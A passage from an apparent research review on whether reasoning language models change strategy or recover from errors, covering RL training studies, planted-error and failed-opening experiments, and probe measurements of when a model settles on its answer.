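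GPT-4o labeled each trace by whether it contained a change of strategy. A trace counted only if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "actually", and a real change of plan, so changes without a cue were not counted. On MATH-500, the labels agreed well with a majority vote of human readers, with a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found changes of strategy in 6.31% of all traces. They report that these changes did not become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. The table gives their results by task, pooled over checkpoints and sampling temperatures.

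| Model and task | Traces with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also combine the three tasks and report an accuracy of 2.57% when the model changed strategy and 16.44% when it did not. This comparison is misleading because, by the figures in the table, about 83% of that model's changes of strategy came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy. Most of the combined gap therefore reflects which task the traces came from.

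The results for mathematics are more informative, but harder problems may also prompt more changes. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the smallest model's accuracy gap in mathematics between traces with and without a change shrank from about 18 points to 8. In crosswords, traces with a change were more accurate overall, but the advantage was not statistically significant when they compared traces on the same puzzle.

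Even a gap on the same problem does not show that changing strategy does harm, because a model is more likely to change strategy in an attempt that is going badly and would often fail anyway. To measure the effect, an experimenter would need to know how the same attempt would have ended without the change. Kou and colleagues cite Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that turning points in a trace coincided with changes in the model's internal state, so some turning points may reflect real uncertainty.

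d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also defined a strict "aha moment" for a given problem and checkpoint. All earlier checkpoints must usually fail on the problem and rarely change strategy on it, and at the current checkpoint the traces with a change must be more accurate than the traces overall. Their detector found this in 1.79% of samples. The result is strong evidence against frequent, sudden breakthroughs in these runs, but the definition would miss a model that gradually learned to recover from mistakes.

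The training was also small in scale, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest trained for 1,000 steps and the others for 500, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, and it never learned Rush Hour. The changes of strategy were also not entirely spontaneous, because the prompts invited the models to reconsider. The crossword prompt told the model to begin with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if its answer failed a check.

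The comparison with a fully trained reasoning model does little to fill this gap. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro give DeepSeek-R1's rate of strategy changes on MATH-500 as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. They also report that the model solved only about 54% of the problems, far below its usual score, which suggests that format or length limits affected its answers.

Their method of counting also calls for some care, because GPT-4o's good agreement on individual traces supports the overall rate but does not guarantee that a trend over training is right. In Kou and colleagues' audit of 60 sentences, human experts found that revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during OLMo-3's training. One language model that judged the same sentences agreed moderately well with the experts on individual sentences but reported a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second model found a rise, as the experts had.

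### Reconsideration triggered from outside

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro then ran the models a second time with an added instruction: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Across 320,000 pairs of answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. The gain was 0.45 points on crosswords and close to zero on Rush Hour. These figures cover all the answers. The gains were larger for the fifth of the answers on which the model had been most uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens.

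In the mathematics result, the second run turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. These counts give a repair rate and a break rate of about 23% each. Accuracy rose only because the model was wrong about two-thirds of the time at first. At the same rates, a model that started at 66% accuracy would lose about 7 percentage points.

The instruction still did more than sampling a second answer would have, since resampling leaves average accuracy unchanged. But the experiment does not show that the model could tell which of its answers needed changing. The result agrees with the earlier prompting experiments, in which asking for another look helped weak models most and could harm strong ones.

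### Fewer ways of starting a solution

A model that rarely changes strategy may have settled on one before it began to calculate. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied this with Countdown, a game where the model must combine three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li knew which ones a model was missing.

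They grouped the solutions by their first number and operation, which they call an entrance. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the solutions 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 both use the entrance "4 ×". The probability of solving the problem through a given entrance is

P(the model chooses the entrance) × P(it reaches a valid solution, given the entrance).

Zhou and Li call the first factor "access" and the second "execution". They studied their own training run, which used an algorithm called PPO, and a public one that used GRPO. They sampled 320 answers per problem and defined coverage as the average share of a problem's valid solutions that appeared at least once.

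| Run | Training step | Accuracy on one attempt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 0.1% | 0.097 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 50 | 5.1% | 0.337 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 275 | 28.5% | 0.111 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25 | 12.1% | 0.467 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 450 | 42.9% | 0.268 |

In the PPO run, coverage rose at first because the base model seldom wrote an answer in a valid format. Coverage then fell by two-thirds from its peak and ended slightly above its starting value. Lost ability on hard problems does not fully explain the fall, because coverage also dropped from 0.564 to 0.286 on the 58 problems that the model could solve at both step 50 and step 275.

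To find where the alternatives disappeared, Zhou and Li gave early and late checkpoints the same valid solutions and measured the probability of each token. In the PPO run, the log probability fell by an average of 4.50 per token in the opening, up to the first operation, which made a typical token there about 90 times less likely. After the first operation it fell by an average of 0.28 per token, which made a typical token only about 1.3 times less likely. The fall in log probability was 16 times as large in the opening as in the rest of the solution in the PPO run, and 11 times as large in the GRPO run.

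Zhou and Li then supplied the opening themselves, with text such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, this raised the share of answers that reached a valid solution through the chosen opening from 0.018 to 0.212. Some rise was bound to happen, since the model no longer had to choose the opening. A better test of execution is to compare two checkpoints given the same openings, and the share rose from 0.113 at step 50 to 0.212 at step 275. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions, even though the model had become less likely to start them on its own.

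The model kept its ability to use even the entrances it seemed to have abandoned. Zhou and Li found 28 entrances that appeared at step 50 but not once in 320 attempts per problem at step 275. When they supplied these entrances, the step-275 model completed 52.9% of its attempts and the step-50 model 47.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

In another test, which comes closer to revision, Zhou and Li took failed attempts at problems that the model had solved at step 50 but could no longer solve at step 275, and inserted a workable start to a solution. The model then reached a valid solution from that start 17.6% of the time. Shorter cues without arithmetic did not help. Asking the later model to use a different method also had little effect, raising coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125. A general request to try again may therefore achieve little if the model does not find a new start by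 itself.

Fewer openings are evidence that a model commits earlier, here more to a method than to an answer, but not that it won't revise. Coverage compares separate attempts at a problem, and a model could start every attempt the same way yet readily abandon that start when it fails. This is hard to observe in Countdown because only about 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain after the opening. Having fewer openings might still limit revision indirectly, because a model that backtracks may choose its new opening from the same small set.

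### Why rewards narrow the choice of openings

Zhou and Li trace the narrowing to the way policy-gradient algorithms learn. This family includes PPO and GRPO, and its members update a model only on attempts that the model has actually made. Let q be the probability of choosing an entrance and μ the success rate after choosing it. The chance that a group of G attempts contains a success through that entrance is

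1 − (1 − qμ)^G.

With μ = 0.5 and 16 attempts, this chance is 99% if q is 0.5 and 8% if q is 0.01. A rare opening seldom earns a reward, even if it works as well as a common one when the model uses it.

The size of the update follows the same pattern. In Zhou and Li's simplified model, the average update to an entrance is q(μ − m), where q is the probability of choosing that entrance, μ is its success rate, and m is the average success rate over all the entrances the language model currently chooses. If an entrance succeeds 20 percentage points more often than average, its update is 0.1 when q is 0.5, but only 0.002 when q is 0.01. An entrance may do badly early in training because the language model has not yet learned to complete it. Training then makes the entrance rare, and it appears too seldom to recover once the language model could use it well.

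The PPO run was especially vulnerable to this because it used one attempt per problem in each update and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts per problem and a small penalty.

The pattern extends to larger models and ordinary mathematics problems. Zhou and Li could not list every solution to these problems, so they measured the entropy of the first calculation, which is higher when a model spreads its attempts over more first calculations. The table gives averages over six benchmarks for models with 7 billion parameters.

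| Model | Training | Accuracy on one attempt | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | base model | 37.9% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5, SimpleRL | reinforcement learning on the base model | 51.0% | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | distillation | 52.6% | 1.24 |
| OLMo-3 | supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3 | then preference training | 50.8% | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3 | then reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 1.14 |

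Reinforcement learning applied directly to the Qwen base model reduced entropy by 30%. In OLMo-3, where it followed two other training stages, entropy fell by about 10% while accuracy rose by more than ten points. An arithmetic problem that asks how many cookies a man baked last year, given how many he has now, illustrates the difference. The Qwen base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers, while the SimpleRL version did so in none of its 64 attempts. OLMo-3 still did so in 6 of 64 attempts after reinforcement learning.

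Supervised training on several solutions to each problem preserved even more variety. In Countdown, a model that Zhou and Li trained this way had a coverage of 0.709 and an accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 0.268 and 42.9% for the late GRPO checkpoint. Coverage was 0.471 with one solution per problem in the training data and 0.766 with eight.

Supervised training can also cause narrowing, so rewards are not the only explanation. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained small models to calculate a variable defined by a chain of other variables. Some training solutions worked forwards, which meant choosing between two branches at the start with nothing to show which one led to the target. Others worked backwards from the target, which required no such choice.

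Training on the forward solutions kept raising accuracy on a single attempt, but the chance of success within many attempts rose and then fell. The models had come to assign high probability to one branch, whether it was right or wrong. With the backward solutions, neither measure fell. Adding a short reason for each choice to the forward solutions also prevented the decline. Nguyen and colleagues found the same contrast under reinforcement learning. Training seems to narrow a model's choices when the data or rewards favour one path without providing a way to identify when that path is right.

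Nguyen and colleagues apply this idea to backtracking. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from a mixture of direct solutions and traces full of checking, and the first word of a response strongly influences which style the model follows. When the researchers started a trace with "Okay" or "Alright", the models wrote longer answers with more backtracking and did better in mathematics. Openings such as "To" led to more direct answers.

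The models did not reliably use the style that suited the question. They tended to answer arithmetic in unusual number bases directly, although forcing them to start with "Okay" improved their performance by up to 60%. They tended to reason at length about capital cities, which made their answers worse. A distilled model may therefore fail to backtrack because of how its trace began, before it had written any step or answer it could be biased toward.

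## Experiments that plant errors in a model's own reasoning

If the opening of a trace can affect whether a model backtracks, an experimenter can learn more by writing part of the trace and seeing what the model does next. The procedure has four steps.

1. The experimenter takes a trace, often one that the model under test wrote, and cuts it at a chosen point.
2. The experimenter alters the last step or replaces the text so far. If the trace comes from a failed attempt, it can stay as it is.
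3. The model continues from there, usually several times.
4. A program counts how many continuations reach the right answer.

The model is still reasoning when it encounters the planted error, so it can still correct it, and because the error was planted, a better first attempt can't explain a recovery. The results seem to conflict. Reasoning models nearly always recovered in one large experiment, but in others a bad opening to the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more.

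### Errors planted in correct traces

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 600 olympiad mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They cut each correct trace at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length and made one of seven changes. The model then continued each altered trace eight times, giving about 2.9 million continuations. The last column shows the median model's change in trace length, calculated from the published averages.

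| Change | Intended as | Change in trace length |
|---|---|---|
| A correct step by another model | harmless | +6% |
| A paraphrase of the whole trace so far | harmless | −37% |
| Random characters mixed into the last step | noise | +18% |
| A Wikipedia paragraph in place of the last step | noise | +158% |
| A wrong reasoning step | misleading | +16% |
| An invented mathematical fact | misleading | +20% |
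| The start of a trace on an unrelated topic | misleading | +35% |

A model counted as having recovered if at least five of its eight continuations were right. By this standard, most models almost always recovered from most changes. The strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps were planted, with some of the model's own reasoning between those steps. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often.

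In one problem, the distilled 14B model had to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is written in front of it. (The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) When the experimenters inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine into its reasoning, the model wrote that the rule was not quite right and went back to the equation. It also recognized that an inserted Wikipedia paragraph on slavery had nothing to do with the problem. When the inserted text was an unrelated reasoning trace about bias in machine learning, the model followed it for a few steps before returning to the problem.

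Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. The published example of a wrong step for this problem says that the new number is 500 plus the original and also 12 less than nine times the original, which is correct. Another language model wrote the planted steps, and if it often wrote harmless ones, models will appear to recover from errors more easily than they do.

A model could also reach the right answer by ignoring the altered text and solving the problem again, without finding the error. The trace lengths suggest that models didn't usually do this. The cuts were spread evenly from 10% to 90%, so a model that always started over would write traces about 50% longer on average, unless its second solutions were much shorter than its first. A wrong step made the median model's traces only 16% longer.

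Von Recum and colleagues then had some models continue altered traces that other models had begun. QwQ-32B recovered in 99.3% of cases from its own traces and in 97.1% from those of the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The smallest model recovered in 65.3% of cases from its own traces and in 67.1% from QwQ-32B's. Recovery therefore depended mainly on which model continued the trace. Some of the small model's failures may have been unrelated to the planted text, since a model that solves a problem once won't necessarily solve it every time.

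The experiment included no models without reasoning training, so it can't show that the training produced this ability. Results on ordinary partial solutions suggest that general ability accounts for much of it. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to 100 GSM8K problems, with and without an arithmetic error. The error lowered Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B's from 95% to 39%. GPT 5.2's accuracy fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall. But the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout, which answers without a reasoning trace, also fell only from 99% to 94%. The models had not written these solutions, and some of their replies referred to "the partial solution" as something they had been given, so the test is closer to checking someone else's work than to revising their own.

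### Doubt, style and the cost of recovery

In von Recum and colleagues' traces, models often expressed doubt, with words such as "Wait", immediately after a planted change. A language model classified the 20 sentences after each change. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share rose sharply after noise and misleading text, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The share of doubt was slightly higher in traces that later reached the right answer.

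Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten text kept the original content but dropped most of the hedging, leaving only 6.8% of sentences expressing doubt. When the models continued from this text, 7.6% of their sentences expressed doubt. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including inserting false statements, and it shortened the traces of seven of the nine models. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to how reasoning models recover.

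This may overstate what the paraphrases show, because rewriting a trace changes more than its level of doubt. The new text is in another model's style, and its confident tone may make the model more likely to stop early. Adding "Wait" after each change tests the effect of doubt more directly. On the logic problems, it raised recovery by 20.5 points when an unrelated trace had replaced an early step, and by 3.0 points after an early paraphrase. After a wrong step, it added less than one point at every cut, probably because the models already recovered from nearly all such errors. An expression of doubt seems to help a model leave an irrelevant line of thought, but the experiment doesn't show that a model needs one to fix an ordinary error.

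Recovery can make a reasoning trace much longer. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled the trace's length on average, though two models account for much of the increase. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much as before even when the inserted step was correct, so repairing errors can't be the only reason for its extra length.

### Openings taken from failed attempts

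Other researchers have used openings that led to wrong answers. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested distilled Qwen models and QwQ-32B on AIME 2024. For each model, the researchers chose ten problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They took one failed trace per problem, kept the first 15% of its tokens and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the models started the same problems from scratch (19.88 points for the distilled 14B model). The researchers call this the "prefix dominance trap".

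The gap for the 14B model shrank to 7.81 points when parallel traces periodically exchanged summaries of up to 256 tokens. A summary can contain a better method or even the right answer, so the receiving trace gets outside help. Still, the result shows that the models could often abandon a bad opening when they saw an alternative. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten problems per model.

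Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, ran a similar test on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, with four failed and four successful traces per problem. Starting from the first 15% of a failed trace lowered accuracy by up to 27.5%, with the largest drop in the distilled 14B model on AIME 2024. Starting from a successful trace raised accuracy by up to 20.2%. Adding "wait" and "however" after the failed openings recovered at most 9.2%. Adding "Wait" had removed most of the blind spot in Tsui's benchmark, where the error was usually a single wrong statement. A failed opening may instead contain an unpromising approach, which a model may not notice by checking its last line.

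These losses need some care, because experimenters chose the openings by how the traces ended. Let v be the chance that a model solves a particular problem from a given opening, and let p be the average of v over all the openings the model writes. Failed traces come disproportionately from openings with a low v, and successful traces from openings with a high v. If the model continues each opening under the same sampling settings, its expected accuracy is

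p − Var(v)/(1 − p) from the openings of failed traces, and

p + Var(v)/p from the openings of successful traces,

where Var(v) is the variance of v. Suppose half of a model's openings lead to the right answer 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Then p is 0.5 and Var(v) is 0.09, so accuracy falls to 0.32 from failed openings and rises to 0.68 from successful ones.

Accuracy will therefore drop somewhat whenever a model's openings differ in quality, even if the model has not kept a particular error. The size of the drop still indicates how much the openings differ. An 18-point drop in this example required openings with success rates as far apart as 80% and 20%, so the first 15% of a trace evidently has a large effect on how the rest turns out.

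Sun and colleagues found that the effect appeared by 15% of the way through the trace and had largely settled by 35%, so they designed a training method that updates the model only on its opening tokens. Kang and colleagues found that models had usually written more than half of the trace before they stated a first candidate answer. If the two results apply to the same traces, the outcome is often settled before there is an answer to revise. This would suggest that models commit when they choose an approach, as in Zhou and Li's experiments with Countdown.

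### Recognising a bad thought without leaving it

The researchers behind *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* replaced the trace from its first word. They used mathematics, science and programming problems, and four kinds of replacement text:

- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
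- a wrong solution by a small distilled model that was not itself under test

In a separate test, they showed the models the same texts and asked whether each was useful. They worded the question to fit the type of flaw. For example, they asked whether the text solved the given question or a different one. The larger models recognised irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly. All the models were much worse at recognising wrong solutions, and worse at this than at solving the problems. However, reasoning models can be good at locating errors in short solutions.

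When the same texts were inserted into the models' own reasoning traces, accuracy fell for every type of text, by as much as 92% of its original value. Larger models did no better, and sometimes did worse. When only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace was inserted, the smallest distilled model tested scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

The researchers read 30 failures of the 70B model in this condition. In 28 of them, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought. In 29, it stopped at least once to re-evaluate its reasoning, but checked only steps within the wrong problem. A trace can therefore contain many checks without the model ever questioning whether it is solving the right problem.

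A general instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or a complete solution to an altered question. In these two cases, the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

The sharp contrast with the recognition test may not be due only to where the text appears. The recognition question specified what kind of flaw to look for, while in the trace the model had to check for flaws without being prompted. The results also don't show whether the network detects the flaw internally but fails to act on it.

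Von Recum and colleagues object that this procedure resembles an attack on the model, because none of the trace is the model's own. In their own experiment, the irrelevant text usually came after some correct work on the right problem, which the model could return to. When the text came early, less correct work came before it, and adding "Wait" made the most difference. The two experiments therefore agree more than their main results suggest. Irrelevant text does more damage when it makes up most or all of the trace so far.

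### Deleting the error instead of continuing

If an error in the prefix hinders a model, deleting the error should help more than letting the model continue. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult mathematics problems in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*. They define a trap as the earliest wrong assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that severely restricts the reasoning after it. A language model with access to the right answer located the traps, and human annotators agreed with 93% of 100 sampled labels.

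Chen and colleagues found traps in 89% of 484 failed traces from four models. This high figure is less surprising given that a trace ending in a wrong answer nearly always contains some uncorrected mistake, and the judge had to find the earliest one that mattered. Comparing restarts from different points is more informative. They cut failed traces either just before the trap, at a later point where the model was checking its work or trying another approach, or at a random point. The table shows the percentage of new continuations that reached the right answer.

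| Model | Cut before the trap | Cut at a later check | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

gpt-oss-20b was 2.6 times as likely to succeed when the trap was deleted as when it continued from a later check. Continuing from a check worked better than continuing from a random point, so the checks helped somewhat, but they seldom undid the original mistake. Tyen and colleagues' experiment with PaLM 2 gave a similar result.

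More than 80% of the continuations were still wrong after the trap was deleted. The model could have repeated the mistake, made a new one, or been unable to solve the problem in the first place. The trap's presence in the prefix therefore can't by itself explain most of the failures in this experiment.

Chen and colleagues also built a system that predicts where a trap is and decides whether to restart. The system raised average accuracy across five benchmarks by 1.7 points for the 4B model, 4.6 for the 8B model and 1.5 for the 20B model, but lowered it by 1.4 points for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers suggest that restarting a strong model often discards reasoning that was nearly right.

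### When a model follows an answer already in the text

A model can also give a wrong answer because the text it was given contains one. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, studied experiments in which researchers corrupt part of a worked solution and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. Corrupting the last third of GSM8K solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 points, but by only 4 points once Garcia removed the closing line, "The answer is…". The original test had therefore mainly measured whether the model copied the stated answer.

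Garcia then varied the reasoning and the closing line separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reasoning in the text | Answer stated at the end | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 100 | 100 |
| wrong | right | 95 | 99 |
| right | wrong | 40 | 35 |
| wrong | wrong | 2 | 5 |

Both models did far better when given wrong reasoning with a right answer than when given right reasoning with a wrong answer. Larger models were less easily misled. When right reasoning ended with a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the right answer, while Qwen 2.5-32B gave it 94% of the time. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model resisted the planted errors no better than the ordinary 7B models, so training on reasoning traces did not protect it, at least in this one comparison.

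These models answered after reading a finished solution, and some could do little but follow it. Qwen 2.5-3B solved only 6% of the problems without a worked solution to read. A model partway through a reasoning trace can still recalculate. The effect is therefore a reason to interpret the other experiments cautiously, not a direct measure of revision.

The warning applies most clearly to the tests with unhelpful thoughts. Wrong solutions and complete solutions to altered questions were two of the most harmful kinds of text in those tests, and the examples of both end with a final answer. A model that accepts the stated answer and stops will fail whether or not it could have found the error. The first tenth of a solution to an altered question, which would rarely contain an answer, did less harm.

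Answers already stated in the traces may also have made recovery look better than it was. Von Recum and colleagues cut correct traces at up to 90% of their length, and many would have contained the right answer by then. A model could then finish correctly by returning to that answer, without working out what was wrong with the planted step. This may partly explain why late changes did less harm than early ones. The problem is less likely in the two AIME studies, because few of their 15% openings would have reached an answer.

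### How far difficulty explains the disagreement

Von Recum and colleagues used problems that every model had solved. Studies of failed openings take those openings from a model's failed traces, so they need problems that the model sometimes gets wrong. Models might therefore recover in von Recum and colleagues' experiments and fail in the studies of failed openings simply because the latter use harder problems.

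Difficulty seems to matter. Most continuations in Chen and colleagues' experiment failed even without the trap. When models continued each other's altered traces, QwQ-32B recovered from nearly all of them and the 1.5B model from about two-thirds, so how hard a text is to repair can depend on the model.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Both AIME studies compared the model's accuracy after an opening with its normal accuracy. The test of the prefix dominance trap used the same ten problems for both measurements, so difficulty was constant, yet accuracy fell by nearly 20 points with the failed opening in place. Irrelevant openings also severely reduced accuracy on benchmarks where the models normally averaged above 70%. Gemma 3 4B correctly finished 95% of GSM8K solutions from a clean start, but only 39% after an arithmetic error.

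Chen and colleagues broke their results down by difficulty, but only after removing all failed traces without a trap. On problems that none of the four models had solved, every trace had failed, so 100% of the remaining traces were certain to contain a trap. On the easiest problems, which three models had solved, 53% did. The filtered data still allow an estimate of recovery, because every correct trace with a trap had escaped it. About a quarter of the traces on the easiest problems should have been failures, all with traps, so roughly half of the traces with a trap on those problems recovered. On problems that only one model had solved, the same estimate gives about one in six. Some of this decline follows from the definition of difficulty, since a problem counts as harder when more models fail it.

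The kind of error probably matters as much as the difficulty of the problem. A planted step is usually a single flaw that conflicts with the correct work around it, whereas the flaw in a failed opening may be the approach itself, which the surrounding text follows. This would also explain why position has opposite effects in the two settings. A later change to a correct trace leaves more sound work for the model to return to, while a later trap in a failed trace leaves less room to recover. Chen and colleagues found that models escaped 16–20% of traps in the first fifth of a trace but only 10–11% of those in the last fifth.

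To tell whether the studies disagree mainly because of the kind of error or the difficulty of the problems, an experiment would need to plant the same wrong step in successful traces on problems that a model solves about half the time, then compare the results with unaltered continuations from the same point. If models recovered as well as they do on easy problems, the kind of error would be the main cause. If they did much worse than they do from the unaltered traces, difficulty would be the main cause. None of these studies ran this experiment, and none tested the same model before and after reasoning training.

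## Measurements of a model's internal state while it reasons

Researchers measure activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token, to study two questions. The first is whether a model that fails to recover from a planted error had still detected it internally, since the text shows only whether the model recovered. The second is whether a model had in effect chosen an answer before writing one down, which counting candidate answers can't show.

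### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations at a chosen point in many reasoning traces and label each example with a known fact, such as the model's final answer. They train the probe on these examples and test it on new traces. If it succeeds, the activations contain enough information to predict the answer. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that it would keep the answer if its reasoning supported a different one.

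Steering tests for cause. Researchers often average the activations over two kinds of example, such as cases in which the model used a tool and cases in which it did not, and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

They then add a multiple of this direction to the activations at one layer while the model writes,

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original activation and α sets the strength and sign of the change. If the model's behaviour changes much more than it does with an unrelated direction of similar size, then v can influence that behaviour. However, steering can push the network into states it would never reach by itself. It shows what a direction can do, and not how far the network relies on it in ordinary reasoning.

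Researchers often compare probes with forced answers, which they get by interrupting the trace and which need no access to activations.

### How early the answer becomes readable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined probes with forced answering to study DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways.

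- A probe read the activations of all the tokens so far. (Simpler probes that read a single token did little better than chance.)
- The model gave a forced answer.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, or replied that it indicated none.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first step, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and still considerable, at 0.227, on the hard questions of GPQA-Diamond.

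They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer can be read from its internal state. A gap between that point and the point where the text reader can identify the answer doesn't necessarily mean that the text misleads. The text reader could reply that no answer was clear yet, so a trace that discussed all four options before naming one would produce a gap even if each step was sound.

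However, much of this text is unnecessary for the final answer. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping the reasoning when the probe's confidence is high saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. At one pair of settings for DeepSeek-R1, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a reasoning trace where the model settles on an answer. They made the model answer after every sentence of the trace and recorded its confidence in that answer. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest one-sentence rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B's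 traces and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's, depending on the benchmark.

One experiment tested whether the text after the boundary matters by randomly changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. When 20% of the numbers after the boundary were changed, the model kept its answer 95% of the time. When the model was given only the text up to the boundary, with 20% of the numbers there changed, it kept its answer 61% of the time. Keeping the answer was easier in the first condition because all the earlier work was intact. The later text still had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

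Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the boundary depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. They may disagree because they used different traces. Scalena and colleagues discarded every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and these are the easy cases in which Boppana and colleagues found the answer readable from the start.

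### Commitment, an easy question or a guess

A probe may be able to predict a model's answer early in its reasoning because the question is easy for the model. On MMLU-Redux, probes could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers soon after it began to reason, while probes on the distilled 1.5B model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The larger model probably knew more of the answers, and a model that recalls the right answer immediately has nothing to revise, whatever it writes afterwards.

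The early answer may also be a guess that the model later drops. Scalena and colleagues found many such guesses in gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500. The model gave them an average probability of 0.69 before replacing them. Traces with such guesses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces on the same problem also tended to pass through the same guesses, which suggests that the problem itself leads the model to particular mistakes.

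In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 dropped a guess after the probe's confidence in it had reached 90%. The question was what a print statement would output in Python 3, and the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its confidence in that answer rose as the model worked through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

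The remaining possibility is that the model commits to an answer early. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. In one of these, about the phrase "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. Such a trace would show unwillingness to revise only if its answer were wrong and the model were capable of correcting it.

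The commitment boundary has a related weakness, because Scalena and colleagues use the complete trace to locate it. If a model held one answer for most of a trace and then switched, the boundary would probably fall at the switch, and the earlier answer would count as an intermediate guess. The finding that answers rarely change after the boundary is therefore partly a result of how they chose the boundary. It still shows that models often keep checking for a long time after they last change their answer.

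### Choices that precede the reasoning

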